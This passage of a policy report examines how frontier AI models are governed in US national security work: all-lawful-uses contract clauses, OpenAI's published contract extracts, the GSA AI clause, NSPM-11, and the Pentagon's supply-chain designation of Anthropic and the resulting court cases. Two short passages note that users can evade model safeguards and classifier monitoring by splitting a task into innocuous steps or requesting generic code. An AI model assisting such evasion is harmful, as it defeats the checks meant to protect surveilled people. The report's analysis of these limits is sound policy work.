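# Governing frontier AI in national security before rules exist

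## What rules are missing, and what is used in their place?

Legislatures have written almost no law on the use of frontier AI models in national security, so officials, developers and contractors rely on older laws and private agreements to settle who may use a model and for what. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as the current versions of Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. Armies and intelligence agencies buy these models because the same model that drafts letters for a bank can also summarise intercepted messages, search software for flaws or help to plan a strike. The developer usually publishes a usage policy, which sets rules on what customers may do with the model. A use restriction is any limit on a customer's use, whether it comes from that policy, a contract or a technical safeguard.

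Suppose a military analyst wants to use a commercial model to turn drone footage and field reports into a ranked list of targets, but the developer's usage policy forbids it. May the analyst go ahead? The case is realistic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained on CNBC on 20 November 2026 that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic describes its limits more narrowly. Urwin (2026), in *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here’s Why*, reported two: weapons that fire without human oversight, and mass surveillance inside the United States.

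Whether the analyst may proceed depends on the contract, because the usage policy binds the Pentagon only as far as the contract adopts it. The analyst may proceed if the contract has an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets the government use the model for any lawful purpose, but not if it adopts the usage policy. The same task can therefore be permitted with one supplier's model and forbidden with another's. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons covers weapon systems, and it is unclear whether software that ranks targets is part of one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that it should count, and that the official definition would have to change to say so. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, found no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

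### Three gaps

No American statute sets out what the military may do with a frontier model. Congress has mostly imposed reporting requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Secretary of Defense must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the autonomous-weapons directive, and report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Substantive rules exist as proposals, some of which a Senate panel approved in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Such provisions usually go into the annual defence authorisation bill. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported that committee staff were still negotiating the bill on 17 November. The House had passed its version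 by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate had not taken up its own since a procedural vote failed in July. Both bills expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress does not pass a final version first.

Contract terms are also unsettled. Michael asked four developers to allow "all lawful use cases". By Urwin's account, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to lift their guardrails for unclassified work and Anthropic refused, yet OpenAI then announced a classified-use agreement with stated limits close to Anthropic's. Terms vary partly because the Pentagon often buys new technology through an other transaction agreement, a flexible arrangement, frequently for prototypes, that is exempt from most ordinary federal procurement rules. The parties start with few standard clauses and negotiate the rest. Standard terms may be coming. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and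 Streamline Procurement* (2026) advised AI suppliers to watch for new requirements after President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) in June.

The third missing rule is a technical standard of fitness, a test that a model must pass before anyone relies on it for a given security task. Anthropic maintains that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but the two sides have no agreed way to measure whether that is true. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability as performing as required without failure under given conditions, but it gives no failure rate and lists no conditions. In it, Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard test methods for review. The methods are to be published only "where appropriate", so outsiders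 may never see them.

Partial standards exist. A Pentagon instruction on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified input, and a human must approve AI changes to functions critical for security or safety. For weapons, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes required tests in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries, but neither it nor the Pentagon instruction covers the analyst with the target list.

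### The law that still applies

The analyst still works under six bodies of general law and policy, which apply to AI as they do to anything else.

- Constitutional rights bind every agency: the Fourth Amendment limits searches, and the First limits what officials may do to a company because of its speech.
- Surveillance law, chiefly the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, determines when an agency needs a court order to collect communications, though it leaves most commercially purchased data outside its reach.
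- The law of armed conflict obliges commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, whatever tool produced the target list.
- Procurement law governs how agencies choose, pay and exclude suppliers.
- Export control law allows the Commerce Department to require a licence before a technology goes to a foreign country or a foreign national.
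- Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires human judgment over the use of force.

US policy under Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports" (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that "human judgment" requires a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate without a person controlling each shot.

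The directive's current text is also somewhat uncertain. The last known version dates from January 2023. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, but no new version seems to have become public by late November. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Pentagon in June to object to a hurried revision, warning that faster fielding could shorten testing and limit commanders' judgment (Gallego, 2026).

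The Pentagon's case for all-lawful-uses clauses starts from this body of law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's position, as First Amendment Watch summarised it, is that a supplier must allow any use the Pentagon deems lawful. A good argument for this position is that commanders answer to elected officials and courts for what they do, while a software company does not. Its weakness is that the older laws govern acts such as a search, a strike or a purchase. They provide little guidance on whether a model is accurate enough to inform the act, or on what happens when its maker changes it during a deployment.

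### How a model reaches a government user

That second problem comes from how the Pentagon gets the software. A developer trains the model. A cloud provider hosts it on government-approved servers. An integrator, often a defence software company, builds the application that connects the model to military data. Government officials then authorise the application to run on a classified network, after which an operator, such as the analyst, can type a request. Anthropic reached classified users through a partnership with the data-analytics company Palantir, and Urwin reports that for a long time it was the only AI company to serve them.

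Each party has different powers over the model. The details vary by contract, but the usual pattern is this:

| Party | Observe use | Refuse a request | Update the model | Cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Only where it runs the service or has cleared staff on the project | Through training, filters and contract terms | Produces every new version | Directly if it runs the service; otherwise by ending the licence or withholding new versions |
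| Cloud provider | Traffic and volume, usually not content | Rarely, under its own terms | Installs new versions | By closing the account |
| Integrator | Through application logs, where the government allows it | By blocking functions in the application | Chooses which model and version the application calls | By removing the model from its product |
| Classified network's officials | Through audit logs | By blocking users or functions | Admit or hold back each version | By withdrawing authorisation |
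| Operator | Own requests only | By discarding the output | No power | No power beyond ceasing to use it |

OpenAI relies on these control points more than on contract wording. It said publicly in February that it would deploy only through the cloud, keep full discretion over its "safety stack" (the filters and monitoring around the model) and keep security-cleared employees involved. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, argued that cloud-only access keeps the model from being built directly into weapons or sensors. Her argument is fair for hardware, but cloud-only access does much less to constrain an analyst, who can read a ranked list off a screen and pass it on.

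The administration's NSPM-11, by contrast, directs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer with full discretion over its safety stack would seem to have at least some of that power, so such discretion is hard to reconcile with the directive unless the contract requires government approval for changes.

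How much control a developer keeps after delivery has already been an issue in court. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim in the Anthropic litigation that the company could manipulate its government model once deployed, but the judges still found that Anthropic had enough influence through training and possible updates. By that reasoning, a developer remains part of the supply chain even when its model runs on a sealed network.

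### Five substitutes for rules

In place of a dedicated law, governments and companies use contracts, voluntary commitments, executive orders, older statutory powers and informal requests. These tools differ most in who can change them and what a court can do about a breach.

Both parties must agree to change a contract, but the government can normally end one for its own convenience. Courts can enforce a contract, usually by awarding money rather than ordering the Pentagon to stop a particular use of the AI. They are still working out which disputes they can hear over agreements made under "other transaction" authority. Someone surveilled in breach of a developer's terms would generally have no claim under the contract, because that person never signed it.

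Voluntary commitments are weaker, since whoever made one can drop it. A developer can change its usage policy without anyone else's agreement, unless a contract fixes the text. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its elements as internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord carries no penalties and creates no new legal obligations, as the National Law Review notes. Courts therefore cannot enforce the accord itself, though a consumer-protection agency could in principle treat a broken public promise as deception.

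The President can revise or revoke executive orders and presidential memoranda alone. Trump used NSPM-11 to rescind President Biden's memorandum on the same subject. Such documents bind agencies but give outsiders little legal recourse. NSPM-11 makes commanders responsible for constitutional and privacy protections, but it ends with a clause that it creates no right enforceable in court, so people affected by violations cannot sue under it. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the document only "pays lip service" to those protections. Someone with standing can still sue over what an agency does under an order if the act breaks a statute or the Constitution.

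Older statutory powers have the most legal force of any substitute for the missing rules. Only Congress can amend them, but an official can decide overnight to apply one to a new kind of product. The Pentagon used two, the procurement provision 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it allows agencies to exclude the supplier from contracts. Courts can review such decisions, and in this case they reached opposite results under the two statutes. Export control is another power of this kind.

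Informal requests leave the least documentation. Urwin reports that the government repeatedly asked Anthropic to remove its safeguards before issuing any order or designation. Officials can withdraw or expand a request, the company can decline it, and there is no obligation for a court to enforce. Courts get involved when a request becomes a threat. In *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, Popular AI (2026) similarly interprets the August ruling in California to mean that the Pentagon may reject a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere, but may not use other powers to punish the supplier for refusing.

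### Timeline, July 2025 to November 2026

Two name changes affect the documents behind these dates. The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since Executive Order 14347 of 5 September 2025, the Congressional Research Service notes, so both names refer to the same department. Federal agencies have been under orders since 29 September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence", so a newer federal document may be about AI without using the term. The statutory definition of artificial intelligence is unchanged for now, the National Law Review adds, and older contracts and regulations keep their wording.

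- **July 2025:** The Pentagon signs a two-year agreement with Anthropic, and similar ones with Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- **27 February 2026:** Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI announces its classified-use agreement within hours.
- **March 2026:** The Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models before release.
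- **5 June 2026:** Trump signs NSPM-11.
- **June 2026:** The Commerce Department uses an export-control letter to restrict a model already on the market.
- **27 August 2026:** A federal judge in California strikes down the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252; Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports a finding of unlawful retaliation.
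- **25 September 2026:** The federal appeals court in Washington upholds the FASCSA designation, as reported in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).
- **29 September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House Accord, and Trump orders the change from "artificial intelligence" to "Super Intelligence".
- **18 November 2026:** The administration asks the full appeals court to refuse Anthropic a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

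## Who decides what the military may do with a model?

The Pentagon and the developer negotiate the limits in each contract. Since January 2026 the Pentagon has tried, with partial success, to end that bargaining by putting the same clause permitting all lawful uses into every AI contract. OpenAI accepted the clause but attached limits to it. Most other suppliers' terms are not public.

### From prototypes to "any lawful use"

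The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made its first large agreements with frontier developers in the summer of 2025. Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies* dates the announcement to 14 July and lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million each. OpenAI had received its award a month earlier, according to Breaking Defense (2025), so only three were new. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement, while Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, called Google's a contract. The ceilings total $800 million, which the Pentagon would spend only if it used every option.

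The parties did not publish the terms of use. Loose terms do little harm in a prototype, where a few engineers and officials can settle doubtful cases by talking. They cause more trouble once many people use a model. In a strategy memo issued on 9 January, Hegseth set out a plan for 2026 to give leading models to all three million military and civilian staff, at every classification level (Department of War, 2026).

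In the memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also gave the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) reported that this instruction went instead to the under secretary for research and engineering.

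One argument for a standard clause is that it saves time. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. The Pentagon would struggle to meet that deadline if it had to renegotiate the terms of use whenever a developer released a model with a new usage policy.

In the memo, Hegseth did not define "lawful" or say who decides doubtful cases, so in practice the Pentagon's own lawyers decide first. He ordered the language included in "any DoW contract", which leaves unclear whether the order covers other transaction agreements, since they are technically not procurement contracts. Michael still asked Anthropic, which held such an agreement, for the same terms. If the Pentagon has since written a standard clause, it does not seem to have published it.

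The Pentagon's published contract guidance covers the truthfulness and "ideological neutrality" of models, not their military uses. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements to support Trump’s ‘truth-seeking’* (Harper, 2026) reports that the guidance came in an October memo from the Pentagon's head of contracting policy. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, contractors get 15 business days to answer a notice about a suspect output and may have to hand over their acceptable use policies. Contracting officers may therefore be collecting the same policies that Hegseth wanted to set aside. That could still serve his aim, since an officer has to read a usage policy to know what the contract must override.

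### Eight suppliers and one partly published contract

The Pentagon has since made agreements for its classified networks. *AI and the DOD*, by the newsletter writer garymarklevin, lists eight companies in what appear to be the Pentagon's own words: SpaceX (which now owns the developer of Grok), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic, which the Pentagon had by then blacklisted, is not on the list. The purpose stated in the announcement is "lawful operational use", but the contracts may contain longer or narrower wording.

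Nobody has published the contract wording for Google, Microsoft, Amazon or the other four. This matters more because not all eight companies do the same job. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle host models that other companies train, so the same model could reach an analyst under the host's terms, the developer's terms or both. Outsiders cannot tell which terms would apply if the two conflicted.

OpenAI is the exception. It published extracts from its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on 28 February, the day after the deal, and added two clauses on 2 March. A definition or an order-of-precedence clause in the unpublished parts of the contract could change what these extracts mean. OpenAI also claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's, but readers cannot check this because Anthropic's contract is not public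 either.

The contract begins with an all-lawful-uses clause and then qualifies it:

| Subject | What the wording rules out | If law or policy changes later |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses that are unlawful, or at odds with operational requirements and established safety protocols | Probably follows the change |
| Autonomous weapons | Independently directing them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Unclear: the testing rule cites the 2023 directive by date, but the ban has no date |
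| High-stakes decisions | Taking over decisions that need human approval under the same authorities | Probably follows the change |
| Private information | "Unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information | Unclear: the clause lists laws by name without fixing a version |
| Domestic law enforcement | Uses that the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the army's role in policing, and other laws do not permit | Probably follows the change |
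| Domestic surveillance (added in March) | Intentional surveillance of US persons, including deliberate tracking with bought data | The ban probably stays, though it opens with "consistent with applicable laws" |

The contract's weapons clause is weaker than OpenAI's stated red line, which is no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The clause forbids this use only where some other rule requires "human control". Directive 3000.09 calls for human judgment, not control of each shot, so the clause, read literally, may forbid very little. A more generous reader would take "control" to mean that judgment, as OpenAI presumably does. OpenAI's confidence rests more on the cloud-only deployment than on this clause.

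OpenAI also says that if the government later weakens its surveillance and weapons laws, use of the model must still meet today's standards, because the contract refers to the laws as they exist now. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a full date only for the weapons directive, 25 January 2023. It identifies the surveillance statutes by name and original year, 1947 and 1978, but Congress has amended both many times, and nobody thinks the parties meant to apply the original versions. Another clause may fix the date of signature as the reference point, in which case publishing it would settle the matter.

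Pentagon policy is easier to change than a statute. Hegseth's January memo also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements, which include Pentagon directives. It is unclear whether the board could waive the weapons directive. If it did, a contract limit that depends on "Department policy" would restrict less, unless OpenAI is right about the freeze.

### Who interprets the clauses, and what follows a breach?

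The published extracts do not specify who has the final say on what the clauses mean. The Pentagon interprets them first, because its staff decide what to type into the model. One of the March clauses begins with what "the Department understands" the surveillance limit to prohibit. This helps OpenAI, because the Pentagon would find it awkward to argue the opposite in a later dispute.

OpenAI has some control over what the military does with its models through the safety stack. It runs classifiers, which are programs that flag certain kinds of request, and says they let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. A classifier can detect a request for a list of addresses, but it cannot determine whether the person had a court order or what happened to the list afterwards. Someone at OpenAI must then decide whether the flagged request breaks the contract, which means interpreting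 any ambiguous wording in it.

If the government breaks the terms, OpenAI says it could terminate the contract, as with any other. Termination would be a drastic response to a single bad query. OpenAI would lose the customer, military users would lose a tool they may depend on, and the Pentagon would still have whatever the model had already produced. The extracts mention no milder step, such as a warning, a suspension of one office or arbitration. OpenAI may be able to block individual requests through its safety stack, which would be more useful than termination, but NSPM-11 may prevent this.

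OpenAI also reports that the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use the service without a new agreement, but that promise does not appear in the two added clauses as published. It is unclear whether the promise covers staff who do intelligence work outside those agencies, such as in the intelligence section of a regional military command. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI's "muddled messaging" that week made its intentions harder to judge.

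The amendments came quickly because critics found a gap in the original contract. It protected only "private information", which did not stop the use of personal data bought from brokers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the first version left legitimate questions open about new ways AI could enable *legal* surveillance.

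### The civilian clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs central purchasing for the federal government, tried to write a standard clause in public. Its first draft, released in March 2026 as *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, went further than anything known from the Pentagon. It gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It also barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", and it overrode any conflicting commercial terms. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes the draft as overriding vendors' safety policies.

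After industry objected, GSA narrowed the licence. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a June redraft that limited it to the purposes and scope of each contract, and to the model's commercially available features. Under that wording, an agency that buys a model to summarise benefit claims does not also get the right to use it for surveillance.

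GSA issued the final text on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from GSA's own purchasing regulation. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that it works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which has no dates yet. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause goes into new GSA solicitations and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. Neither article describes a return of the any-lawful-purpose licence, so the narrower June version has probably survived.

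Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the final clause still overrides suppliers' commercial agreements. The clause therefore prevails wherever it conflicts with a supplier's usage policy, though the policy may still apply to matters the clause doesn't cover. The government can also suspend its use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed a performance problem. Civil-liberties groups mostly welcomed the final text. But Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried, in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, that the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" could become a pretext for rejecting suppliers.

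The clause covers purchases made through GSA. It would probably apply to a Pentagon office that orders a model from a GSA schedule, but it does not govern agreements the Pentagon negotiates directly, including those for classified networks.

### Where the limit sits

A developer can put the same limit in a contract, in a usage policy, or in the model and the software around it, and the choice affects how the limit fails.

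Contract limits fail when the parties interpret them differently, or when the customer breaks them without the developer finding out. The second problem is worse on a classified network, where a developer without cleared staff may not see how the model is used. GSA's March draft would have required "eyes off" handling of government data in civilian agencies, with human review only where the supplier needed it to run the service or respond to an incident. This is sensible for privacy, but it would have made misuse harder to spot there too.

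A usage policy usually fails at signing if the contract does not adopt it. OpenAI therefore has a point when it criticises other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work.

Technical limits work even if the user has never read the contract, but they sometimes block lawful uses and allow unlawful ones. A model trained to refuse surveillance requests may refuse a lawful search for a missing soldier but help with an unlawful search phrased as a database exercise. It responds to the text it is given and usually cannot check who the people in a dataset are or whether a judge has approved the search. An analyst can also get around the limits by splitting a job into steps that look harmless.

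Filters and instructions placed around a model are much easier to remove than behaviour learned in training. GSA's March draft would have banned refusals based on a supplier's policies, but the ban did not require anyone to retrain a model. On the natural reading, a developer would have had to switch off its filters but could have left trained refusals alone. A developer who wanted to keep a particular limit would therefore have been better off training it into the model.

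### A million residents' location data

Suppose a military command buys three months of phone-location records from a data broker. The records cover a million residents of one American city. The command wants a model to find people who repeatedly visited places near a base, work out where they live and rank them by how suspicious their movements look. May it use the model for this?

The law is unclear. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past location records from a phone company. The Court did not decide whether an agency needs one to buy similar records on the open market. Government lawyers can therefore argue that the purchase is lawful, as the command's lawyers do in this example.

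An all-lawful-uses clause lets the command proceed on that advice. The developer may think the advice is wrong, but the clause gives it no separate ground for refusing.

The result is the opposite when the contract names a prohibited use. If it forbids using the model to track residents with commercially bought location data, the command may not proceed, even if its lawyers advise that the tracking is legal. But a broadly drafted ban might also stop the command from using the same records to plan evacuation routes, which requires crowd counts but no names.

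The most confusing wording is a prohibition tied to existing law, such as a promise not to conduct surveillance that violates the Fourth Amendment or the surveillance statutes as they stand on the day of signing. On that day, the prohibition allows exactly what the all-lawful-uses clause allows, including any analysis that existing law does not forbid. It adds protection only if Congress later permits something that was illegal at signing.

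| Wording | Today, on the lawyers' view | If Congress later bans the analysis | If Congress later expressly permits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lawful uses | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Named prohibition | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden until the parties amend the contract |
| Tied to law at signing | Allowed | Forbidden by the new statute | Allowed, unless a court finds that the old law forbade it |

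OpenAI tightened its contract within days. The February text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, in line with existing authorities. Under that wording, the command could have argued that broker data is not private and that a search near one base is not unconstrained. The March text explicitly prohibits deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data, so the command's plan almost certainly breaks it.

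The March clauses still have gaps. They protect "U.S. persons and nationals", which includes citizens and permanent residents but excludes many foreign students and temporary workers among the million. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could also allow a search aimed at foreign agents that processes everyone else's records. The command might say that it was tracking the agents and merely processing the rest. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the model has to follow everyone's movements to decide whose are suspicious, but the extracts do not show who would settle the dispute.

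The safety stack might not catch the plan either. The records could reach the model as device numbers and coordinates, with no sign of where they came from. Or the analyst could ask only for code that groups coordinates by overnight location, as many harmless programs do, and then run it on another computer.

### Should the government or the supplier set the limit?

The argument for letting the government decide starts with accountability. Voters can remove the officials who decide how the country uses force, Congress can cut off their funding, and courts can review much of what they do. A developer's executives face none of these checks. If people die because of a refusal, the executives do not have to explain it to a congressional committee or to the families of the dead.

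The argument is also practical. Commanders need to know before an operation what their tools will do, and they cannot plan around a company's reading of its own policy. Rules that vary by supplier also produce arbitrary results. A company allowed to refuse surveillance might later refuse to support a war that its chief executive dislikes. Defenders of this view can accept that some uses of AI are dangerous, but they think Congress should forbid those uses for everyone.

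This argument counts against OpenAI's contract as well as Anthropic's position. A supplier with full discretion over its safety stack can block a lawful request without asking a court or an elected official. If the Pentagon objects to private vetoes in principle, it is hard to see why the Pentagon accepted this one, unless unpublished terms limit OpenAI's discretion.

The contract texts also weaken the argument. Until Congress acts, an all-lawful-uses clause leaves the decision to Pentagon officials and their lawyers, who often make it in secret, whereas "elected government" suggests a public decision by Congress. Some of the limits these officials and lawyers apply are Pentagon policies, which they can rewrite.

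The March amendment creates a further problem for the Pentagon. If its ban on tracking people with purchased data goes beyond existing law, the Pentagon has accepted a supplier's limit on lawful conduct and can evidently tolerate such limits. If the ban only restates the law, the Pentagon has kept to its principle, but OpenAI has gained little. OpenAI says the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, which suggests the ban restates the law. But the government has never clearly accepted that buying location data is illegal, so the wording on purchased data looks like a real concession by the Pentagon.

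A supplier can argue that, like any other company, it is free not to sell. Declining a contract takes no power away from the government, which can buy from a competitor or build its own model. The supplier may also know better than the government where its model fails, and it would be strange to require a company to supply a product for a use it considers unsafe.

Suppliers can also argue that the law may be out of date. When Congress wrote the surveillance statutes, following a million people would have taken an enormous staff, and that practical limit protected people whom the law did not. A model removes much of the need for staff because it can combine individually dull records into a profile of each person's home, work, religion and friendships. A contract that forbids only illegal surveillance cannot address Brown's worry about legal surveillance. On this view, a supplier that refuses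 is declining to take part until the law is updated.

Critics reply that the freedom not to sell is harder to defend when only a few companies can make the product. OpenAI says several other frontier developers generally share its red lines. If all of them refused the same use, they would in effect set a national rule without a vote. The Pentagon's list of eight suppliers makes this less likely for now, but it also means one company's refusal may change only who does the work. Companies can also change their terms quickly. OpenAI tightened its terms within days under public criticism, and it could loosen them under commercial pressure. Brown himself argued that people should not have to rely on trust in either AI labs or intelligence agencies.

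A supplier has a stronger case for restricting military use of its model before signing a contract than after. If the contract names a prohibited use, the Pentagon knows what it is buying and can go elsewhere. A general power to refuse later gives no such warning and is hard to reconcile with a promise to allow all lawful purposes. Even GSA's first draft left companies free not to bid, so none of these texts takes away the right to decline. But they do not guarantee that a company that declines will lose only the sale. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused its terms. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the appeals court's decision to uphold that exclusion could make contractors more careful about discussing such disputes publicly.

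## What happens when the government and a developer cannot agree on terms?

Normally the government buys from another supplier. When the Pentagon and Anthropic failed to agree in February 2026, the Pentagon did that, but it also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes and told military contractors to stop dealing with the company. A federal court in California struck down one designation in August. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, which keeps Claude out of military systems for now.

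### From praise to an ultimatum

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out a history that the two sides mostly agreed on. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance, and from March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

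In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept an all-lawful-uses clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Michael from December to early March. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

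Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, later described the meeting in a sworn statement that the government did not dispute. By her account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency.

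Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The threat is well documented, but he never carried it out. It is doubtful whether the act goes that far. Its clearest use is to move a government order ahead of other customers' orders, and no court seems to have decided whether it can force a software company to drop its terms of use.

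### The announcements came before the paperwork

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as payroll.

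The justification came after the weekend. Michael finished a four-page risk memo on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the prohibition into contracts with defence suppliers.

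Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two statutes have different routes to judicial review. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under FASCSA has 60 days from notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic took its other claims, including its challenges to Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, to Lin's court in San Francisco.

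### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

The Pentagon used 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which is part of FASCSA. It resembles 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in purpose, but the differences in wording and procedure decided much of the litigation.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency |
| What it protects | National security systems and the technology bought for them | Information technology that the agency buys, including software and services |
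| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Internal advice | A joint recommendation that, under Pentagon regulations, rests on a risk assessment by the intelligence under secretary | A joint recommendation by the agency's chief acquisition and information officers |
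| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company | Not required by the statute before the decision | Required before the decision, with 30 days to respond |
| Urgent cases | No separate exception | The agency may act first, then give notice and consider the company's response |
| Report to Congress | Required, with a discussion of less intrusive measures | Required, but the agency may delay it in urgent cases |

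Congress passed § 3252 out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code from a globalised industry. An American company that openly refuses a contract term does not fit that concern well. FASCSA covers such a company more easily, because under it any person can be the source of the risk. But its list of acts begins with sabotage and malice, so a judge could reasonably read "otherwise manipulate" as limited to similar conduct.

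### The Pentagon's operational case

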